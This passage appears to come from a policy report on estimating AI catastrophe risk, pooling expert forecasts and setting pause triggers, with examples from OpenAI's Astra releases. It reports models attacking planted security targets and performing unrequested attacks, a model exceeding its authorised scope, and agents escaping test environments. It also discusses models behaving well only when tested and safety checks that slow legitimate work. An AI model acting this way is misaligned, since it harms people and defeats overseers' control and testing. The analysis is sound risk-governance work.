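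After months of exchanging arguments, AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median expert put it at about 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. This eightfold difference can't be explained simply by neither side having heard the other's reasons.

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 79 per cent of the experts completed all three rounds. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. Panellists gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance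 of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities into a total, because they did not ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably related. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, that chance could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5 per cent.

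None of the 24 categories was called loss of control. The closest was AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with people's. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was 9 per cent with "pragmatic" safeguards, down 8 percentage points from about 17 per cent without them. The estimate for dangerous capabilities was higher, at 21.5 per cent without safeguards and 12 per cent with them, but that category also covers deliberate misuse and accidents.

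| Source | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI misalignment within five years | About 17%, or 9% with safeguards (means) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid (median expert) |
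| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) |

The first two rows cover roughly the same period, yet 17 per cent is more than 200 times 0.08 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the difference in the size of the events, since 10 per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people, far more than a million deaths. The Delphi threshold may be even lower than it looks. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the wording as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years, which leaves unclear whether the harm must come from one event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would add up to more than $100 billion without any single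 disaster.

At least one panellist seems to have counted this way. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a note in which the panellist calls the question "severely flawed" because substantial harm has already happened. The panellist reasons that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would already exceed $1 million.

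Recruitment may also have raised the Delphi figures. Saeri and colleagues accepted people who nominated themselves, and acknowledge that such volunteers may worry more about AI than other experts do. They describe their results as a summary of belief and do not claim that the numbers match real frequencies. For dangerous capabilities, they give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, which shows how far the average might move with a different sample of similar people. The interval would be just as narrow if all of them shared the same mistake.

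The Institute's figures depend on assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. To get a single number, an assessor has to assign a probability to each scenario. If the assessor gives slow progress an 80 per cent chance and rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and rules out anything in between, the probability of the catastrophe by 2030 is about 0.26 per cent, with three-quarters of that coming from the rapid scenario.

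None of these answers fits the developer's question, and converting one to fit depends heavily on the assessor's own assumptions. A 17 per cent chance over five years is about 3.7 per cent a year if the rate is constant. Divided equally among twenty similar developers, that is 0.18 per cent each. If one such catastrophe in ten involved an escape and reached $10 trillion, the developer's share would be about 0.018 per cent a year, or 1 in 5,500. The constant rate, the twenty developers and the one in ten are the assessor's guesses, and together they reduce the panel's 17 per cent by a factor of more than 900.

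### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so.

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
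|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts made all four happening about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But the outcomes are hardly independent, since unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain all of them. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. For 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

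*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest, run in 2021 by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional superforecasters also badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters underestimated it again in his follow-up for 2023, and experts underestimated it even more. In the Institute's tournament, the forecasters were further off than the experts, so these results don't show that either group is generally better at predicting AI.

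Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had mentioned a similar result for political experts, who did worse than crude extrapolation. It suggested that AI might be easier to forecast because long-run progress in many technologies has been regular. Regular trends may help a panel judge when agents will be able to copy themselves, but the panel has no trend in AI catastrophes to extend.

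The most important result for the developer is that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Nobody can therefore use the two groups' track records to choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The result also weakens the case for applying Cooke's weights to forecasts of a catastrophe, although a correlation may still appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

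### Combining the answers

Suppose five specialists estimate the probability of the developer's catastrophe at 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The median and the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product) are both 0.001. The arithmetic mean is 0.022, about 22 times as high, and 90 per cent of it comes from the highest estimate. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, the expected cost is $10 billion using the median or geometric mean and $222 billion using the arithmetic mean.

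Changing a single answer shows what each rule responds to.

| Change | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| The highest estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0.10 |
| The lowest estimate falls from 0.00001 to one in a billion | 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.022 |

One very high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates, and a single answer of zero makes it zero whatever the other experts answered. One extreme answer has little effect on the median, which is a drawback if that answer comes from an expert who has discovered a real danger.

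The right rule for combining the specialists' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each holds a different theory and the developer considers all five theories equally likely, it should use the arithmetic mean, just as it would average over the possible values of an uncertain frequency. If they share one theory and differ only through errors that multiply or divide the true figure, the median or the geometric mean is better. In the Institute's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. That supports pooling in general, but the comparison was with individuals, not with other ways of pooling, and most of the questions were not about one-in-a-thousand events.

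Weighting the answers equally is also a choice. If the developer reads the specialists' reasons and then gives the highest estimate a weight of 5 per cent, dividing the rest equally among the others, the weighted mean is 0.0076. The developer should fix the rule for combining the answers before seeing any of them, since otherwise it could pick whichever result it likes. It should also publish the five answers so that readers can apply a different rule.

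Pooling rules also help explain the published surveys. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Institute reports medians. If nine people answered 2 per cent and one answered 80 per cent, the mean would be 9.8 per cent and the median 2 per cent.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across their questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from the uncertainty each expert reported. An assessor who collects a single number from each expert loses the uncertainty within each expert's forecast, but can keep it by asking for a low, a middle and a high value.

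### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on these numbers. They describe three ways to support a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but there is no such theory of AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they think amounts here to putting a number on a feeling. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons that others can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch does not qualify.

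They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill with very rare events. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, can barely penalise large errors about such events. For one yes-or-no event, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If a catastrophe's true yearly probability is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who says 1 per cent is wrong by a factor of 100, but in a year without a catastrophe scores 0.0001, which is almost perfect. By the rule of three, showing at the usual 95 per cent level that the forecaster's 1 per cent estimates were too high would take about 300 unrelated events with that estimate, none of which happened.

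One reply draws on Kaplan and Garrick's view that probability exists to deal with a lack of data. A developer that keeps running its agents is already acting as if the risk were low enough, so it has good reason to state that judgement. But stating the judgement does not make it accurate, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute its accuracy.

Another reply is that forecasting is more than a feeling when the results can be checked, since the tournament's participants easily beat the public on questions that have resolved. This helps with the parts of the developer's question that resemble those resolved questions, such as whether next year's agents will be able to obtain outside computers. It does not answer the criticism for the step from escape to $10 trillion of harm.

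A third reply, probably the most useful in practice, is that many decisions do not need an accurate number. Ranking the escape above the customer data leak requires a probability of only one in a million, and even the lowest of the five specialists' estimates is ten times that. This reply would not work for a rule that required action above 1 per cent, because the median and the arithmetic mean of the same five estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger where a law or company policy depends on the exact figure than where every serious estimate leads to the same decision.

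### A figure fit to enter

The frameworks allow expert judgement, so whether a figure belongs in the assessment depends mostly on how the developer obtained it. The assessment should include the exact question, the panellists' fields and interests, their first and final answers with reasons, their results on any seed questions, and the rule for combining their answers. Without these details, the figure is little better than one employee's guess, and another assessor could not repeat the exercise with different people.

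Some faults show up in the answers themselves.

| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| The figure answers a different question | The developer enters 3 per cent, the tournament's figure for extinction by 2100, as its own risk for the year |
| The answers contradict each other | A panellist gives 2 per cent for an escape and 3 per cent for an escape followed by $10 trillion of harm |
| The answers ignore time | A panellist gives 1 per cent for one year and 1 per cent for ten |
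| Agreement came without reasons | The range narrows from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 3, and nobody mentions new evidence |
| One person decides the result | The highest of five answers supplies 90 per cent of the mean |

If a panellist's answers contradict each other, the assessor can often fix this easily by showing them both answers and asking which they meant. If one person's answer determines the result, the developer should examine that person's reasons before giving the answer more or less weight. If the question itself was wrong, the only real remedy is to ask a corrected one. If the developer has no time for that, it can enter a wide range of probabilities, label it as judgement and describe the disagreement.

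An elicited figure also needs a date. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes that participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent figures come from people who had not yet seen it.

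## Deciding when to act on incomplete evidence

Once a developer has estimated a risk, it still has to decide whether the estimate justifies acting. Suppose the hypothetical developer could pause work on its agents while it strengthens its safeguards. The pause would cost $2 billion and prevent the $10 trillion catastrophe.

### The expected-cost threshold

The usual rule compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the pause, L the harm and C the cost of the pause. The developer should pause if

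p × L > C, so p > C/L

Here C/L is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

The five-step risk model gave 0.00036, which is above the threshold of 0.0002. But if the errors in the five steps are independent, the model's 90 per cent range runs from 0.00003 to 0.004, and there is about a 65 per cent chance that the correct figure is above the threshold. Three of the five specialists put the figure above the threshold and two put it below.

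Someone applying the rule strictly would ignore the spread and use the model's average, about 0.001. The expected harm is then $10 billion, five times the cost of the pause. This calculation is right for someone who trusts the average, but the average depends mostly on the top of the range, where the developer has the least evidence. A sceptic can therefore accept the rule and still reject the result.

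The rule also assumes that the pause removes the whole risk. If the pause removes only a share e, the threshold becomes C/(e × L). For example, if the same agents go back to work under slightly better safeguards, the pause might remove a tenth of the risk, which would put the threshold at 0.002, twice the model's average. The developer may therefore gain more from estimating e than from refining p.

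The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company worth $100 billion that counted only its own losses would pause only if the probability of harm were above 2 per cent. At 0.1 per cent it would continue, although it should pause if it counted everyone's losses. This is an argument for having someone other than the company set the rule.

### Precaution against the worst case

Precautionary principles are meant for cases where the evidence cannot settle the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version doesn't require governments to act, but a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin called for precautionary measures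 whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment. Neither version specifies how likely the harm must be.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a narrower principle. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He observes that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. The risk matrix that ranked an escape below a data leak has the same flaw. Politicians may also delay a precaution without good reason when it costs money now and its benefits are far in the future. His remaining argument relies on the distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not.

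For decisions under uncertainty, some decision theorists recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, the pause loses $2 billion and carrying on loses $10 trillion, so maximin favours the pause regardless of how likely either loss is. But it would also favour a pause that cost $9 trillion, or one intended to prevent a far-fetched disaster.

Maximin should therefore apply only under certain conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed four in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. The threat must also be realistic.

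The developer's case meets these conditions only in part. A $10 trillion catastrophe is unacceptable, and nobody has a reliable probability for it, although Kaplan and Garrick would reply that a degree of belief is always available. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because many people who want AI agents expect them to speed up medical research and do not consider that a minor gain. To judge whether the scenario is realistic, an assessor can ask for some evidence at each step. Agents have left a test environment and reached outside servers, and tests suggest that they have many of the skills needed to copy themselves. Only argument supports the step from escape to $10 trillion of harm. The scenario is realistic enough to justify some precaution, but the case for ignoring probabilities altogether is weak.

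Sunstein's principle doesn't require maximin. A developer could apply it more moderately by agreeing to pay more than the expected harm, as people do when they buy insurance. If it is willing to pay up to three times the expected harm, the threshold for the pause falls from 0.0002 to about 0.00007, and four of the five specialists' estimates then exceed it. The multiple of three depends on how much the developer dislikes the worst case, not on the evidence, so the developer should choose it before seeing which decision it produces.

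### Keeping options open

Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs should make people more conservative about activities that do permanent damage. For example, delaying a dam for a year leaves time to learn how valuable the valley is before flooding it permanently, and the dam can still be built later. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this to buying a financial option, which gives the buyer the right but not the obligation to do something later. He argues that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the ability to prevent it.

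Suppose the developer is considering giving its agents free access to outside servers, which would be worth $6 billion over the agents' commercial life. The developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the agents have a dangerous flaw. If they do, the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 100. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $5 billion. The developer could instead spend six months running more tests, but the delay would reduce the value of the access to $5 billion.

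| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Grant access now | $6 billion − $5 billion = $1 billion |
| Never grant access | $0 |
| Wait, then grant access only if the tests find no flaw | 0.95 × $5 billion = $4.75 billion |

A developer that compared only the first two choices would grant access now. Waiting is worth much more, because the developer can then use what it learns.

The figure for waiting assumes that the tests always find the flaw. If they find it with probability d, waiting is worth $4.75 billion × d, which is better than immediate access only if d is above about 21 per cent. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could reduce d below that level. Delay alone has no value in this calculation, so a developer that pauses should be able to state what it expects to learn.

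A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot reverse that decision, but one that runs agents on its own servers can withdraw a permission the same day, provided that no agent has copied itself elsewhere. The second developer could grant the permission to a few agents for a month before granting it to all of them. This would give up some revenue but keep most of its ability to reverse the decision.

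### Risks on both sides

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strongest forms of the principle are "literally paralyzing". They forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk.

Pausing AI development can delay models that security teams would use to find flaws before attackers do, which can leave those flaws open for longer. OpenAI has accepted a similar drawback with Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

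Competition can also make a precaution harmful. Suppose a pause would lower the developer's probability of causing the catastrophe by 0.0005, but would let a less careful rival take the lead and raise the rival's probability by 0.0004. The net reduction is 0.0001, half of what would justify spending $2 billion. If the rival's probability rose by more than 0.0005, the pause would increase the overall risk.

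This objection defeats any rule that considers the danger on only one side. It doesn't show that pausing is usually as risky as carrying on. The claims that the rival would gain the lead and that it is less careful need evidence as much as the claim about escape does. A developer has a financial interest in accepting both claims about the rival.

### How much evidence to demand

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. He wrote that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. If only harm that has already occurred counts as evidence, a rule to prevent loss of control could not meet this standard until after control had been lost.

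Newsom then asked three experts to lead a report on how California should approach AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, not only observed harms. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The example establishes the principle, but it makes the case for AI look stronger than it is. Physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, and there is no comparable theory of how AI agents behave after an escape.

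Bommasani and colleagues also quote an early edition of the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting also distorts the evidence. Companies disclose selectively. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also find some harms much easier to study than others, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it occurs. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think the earlier successes led engineers to neglect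 safety warnings. Nine successes in a row are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 28 per cent.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more proof, but a party with a stake in the outcome can still be right that the evidence is weak.

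The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but regard it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 goals that would produce evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports and documentation of how a developer would shut a system down.

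Narayanan and Kapoor doubt forecasts of catastrophe. They reject the precautionary principle and do not want governments to commit to drastic measures based on speculative estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they instead recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm without having to predict its exact form. They worry that keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

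Resilience against an escape would mean that banks, hospitals and hosting companies could detect rogue agents and cut them off. This would reduce the last two probabilities in the developer's risk model, and would be worth doing even if no agent ever escaped. But resilience relies on people being able to recover and learn from what went wrong. If regaining control is impossible, as in the most severe form of loss of control, they may have no chance to do either. How far to rely on resilience therefore depends mainly on whether each harm would be small enough to survive, and the evidence doesn't settle that.

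The two camps disagree less about cheap measures than about costly ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can count against a ban. The expected-cost rule partly explains why the camps disagree more about costly measures, as some invented figures show. The monitoring cost is based on a developer that spends $1 billion running the agents it monitors, and on an estimate from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

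| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and an outside assessment | $5 million | 1% | 0.00005 |
| Monitoring of all agents | $200 million | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Pause that solves the problem | $2 billion | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Pause that brings slightly better safeguards | $2 billion | 10% | 0.002 |

The reports and the monitoring are worth paying for even at probabilities well below the model's 0.00036, so a sceptic who thinks that figure is several times too high could still support both. But even a cheap measure has to reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. If the reports removed only 0.01 per cent of the risk because nobody acted on them, the probability needed to justify them would rise to 0.005, well above the model's figure.

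The order of the measures also matters. If monitoring comes first and halves the risk, the model's best estimate falls from 0.00036 to 0.00018, and even a pause that would solve the problem no longer passes at that estimate. The average falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the pause still passes at that level.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already faces from older technology such as search engines. This helps with misuse, because criminals can already look up much of what they need. It gives less guidance on loss of control, because that risk is entirely new.

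### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

AI companies mostly avoid the problem of estimating p by using capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

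In August 2026, OpenAI acted before it knew whether its Astra model met the definition of Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that internal evaluations over a few days and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

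A "cannot rule out" trigger reverses the burden of proof, because precautions start unless someone can show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Suppose a month of stricter controls costs $50 million, and a month of running a Critical model without them would cause $1 billion of expected harm. The controls are then worth having if the chance that the model is Critical is above 5 per cent, so waiting until the company was 95 per cent sure would be far too late.

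| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | It announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
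| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra |

The July pause followed a control incident that did not involve Astra, while the August finding followed a set of test results. A developer that watched only for capability thresholds would have had no rule that applied in July.

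OpenAI had much better evidence for its designation in September than for its announcement in August. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the V8 browser engine, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of its definition, which refers to "many" critical systems, although a browser and an operating system are arguably not "many".

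The later finding confirmed the earlier suspicion, so the precautionary trigger put stricter controls in place 25 days sooner. This one success doesn't show how often such a trigger would stop work on a model that later proved harmless.

At the Critical level, release required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that it had them. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. If ten such tricks each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working on Astra, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one got past its refusals, which is why the company also relies on filters and monitoring.

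To test for unauthorised actions by the model itself, the company placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol attacked these targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. No attempts in 100 tests would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent. Later in September, AISI reported the simulations in which a pre-release Astra had completed attacks that nobody requested. Neither result invalidates the other, but an outside body with a say in the release might have wanted to see both before deciding.

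### Who can move a trigger

At every stage, OpenAI ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra too. Outside testers can embarrass a company that ignores them, but they cannot stop a release unless someone gives them the power to do so. Signatories of the EU's Code at least have to justify their risk tiers to the AI Office.

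OpenAI can also rewrite its thresholds. On 18 August, eleven days after the "cannot rule out" finding, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The changes it described made the rules stricter, with more monitoring, stronger isolation and more evidence of alignment during training. But OpenAI could loosen its rules just as quickly when a model may have reached a threshold.

One of OpenAI's new rules is a good small-scale trigger. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because the rule sets a deadline and a default action, nobody has to convince others that the violation is real before work stops. However, the rule is slow. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes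 of concerning activity surfacing, so an agent might have an hour before anyone stopped it.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the decision to the company's own judgement. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

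Here the trigger was propensity rather than capability. A propensity trigger suits loss of control better, because that risk depends on what an agent does without being told to, but it is harder to define in advance. "Reliably" could mean one violation in 100 runs or one in a million, and a company that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It can still pause, but doing so is now largely voluntary.

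The argument about the less careful rival supports this change. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the total risk may barely fall, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops. But if twenty developers with similar models all adopt the same exception, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if they all agreed that their safeguards were inadequate. The exception also depends on a judgement about rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders can hardly check. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is hardest, which is usually when competitors are close.

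A law that applied to all developers in a market would remove much of the competitive reason for the exception, because pausing would not hand the lead to a rival under the same law. Foreign rivals would still be a concern. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments that set thresholds to keep the ability to adapt them over time, and to replace the measure itself if necessary. This is sensible because models outgrow tests within months, and a fixed trigger would eventually measure the wrong thing. But it is dangerous to let a company that has just reached a trigger move it alone.

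### A trigger for the developer

The hypothetical developer could write its own trigger along these lines.

| Part of the trigger | The developer's rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | The developer cannot rule out that its agents could copy themselves to an outside server and keep running there |
| Evidence | Its own tests of each step, repeated by an outside evaluator |
| Action | It withdraws the agents' access to outside networks within one hour |
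| Who can pause | The head of safety, without anyone else's approval |
| Who can resume | The board, with the outside evaluator's written agreement |
| Condition for resuming | Staff regain control in all of 60 realistic rehearsals |
| Changes to the rule | Stricter rules apply at once, and looser ones only after six months |

By the rule of three, 60 clean rehearsals would put the upper limit on the failure rate in rehearsal conditions at about 5 per cent. The developer could require 300 clean rehearsals to lower that limit to 1 per cent, but each rehearsal takes staff time, and the agents change every few months, so the version being tested might be out of date before the series ended.

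The six-month delay stops the developer from weakening the rule to release a particular model. It would also keep a badly designed rule in force for half a year, so the developer might let the outside evaluator waive the delay. An evaluator that gets most of its income from the developer would be a poor choice for that role.

This trigger will sometimes stop agents that were never dangerous. If each false alarm costs $100 million in lost business and the developer expects one a year, the trigger is worth having if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000.

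## Recording the assessment and checking it

A trigger is of little use unless the people who must apply it can find it and the estimate behind it in a document that others can check. Organisations usually keep this information in a risk register, which lists each risk with its likelihood and impact. In 2024, American auditors reviewed government agencies' required assessments of AI risks with almost no past cases.

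### Seventeen assessments and one likelihood

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. Nine agencies sent 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then reviewed all 17. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes six basic activities from federal guidance and rates whether each assessment addressed them fully, partly or not at all.

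| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify risks, including their likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk from likelihood and impact together | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks they address | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

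Only one assessment gave a likelihood, and none measured both the probability and the size of a harm.

The agencies said that 90 days was too short and that uses of AI were changing quickly. Officials at CISA, the DHS agency that coordinated the work, added that historical data was scarce and might remain so. DHS's template was also incomplete because it did not prompt agencies to give likelihoods or levels of risk, or to match measures to risks.

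The poor matching of safeguards to risks probably had more to do with the template than with the lack of data. Even without historical data, an agency can write down which risk a backup system addresses, yet no assessment did this fully. One mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them. GAO gives the missing levels of risk as one reason for the poor matching. Without those levels, an agency can't tell which risk deserves money first, but it can still draw a bow-tie diagram that connects each safeguard to a cause or consequence.

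GAO checked whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate. An agency that wrote "low" for likelihood and "high" for impact without giving reasons might have done better in the review than one that explained why it couldn't estimate the likelihood.

DHS agreed to correct its guidance and planned to finish by 31 March 2025. Its revised template of August 2024 allowed for percentages or rankings but still did not fully cover likelihood. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and DHS later paused related work during a wider review of infrastructure policy. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and the expected completion date was 31 March 2027, two years later than planned.

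### Worst cases and likelihood bands in the UK

The UK government publishes likelihoods in its National Risk Register, including some for events without a close precedent. The register is the public version of a classified assessment. Its July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5 and place its likelihood in one of five bands.

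| Likelihood score | Probability within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks because these can change much faster.

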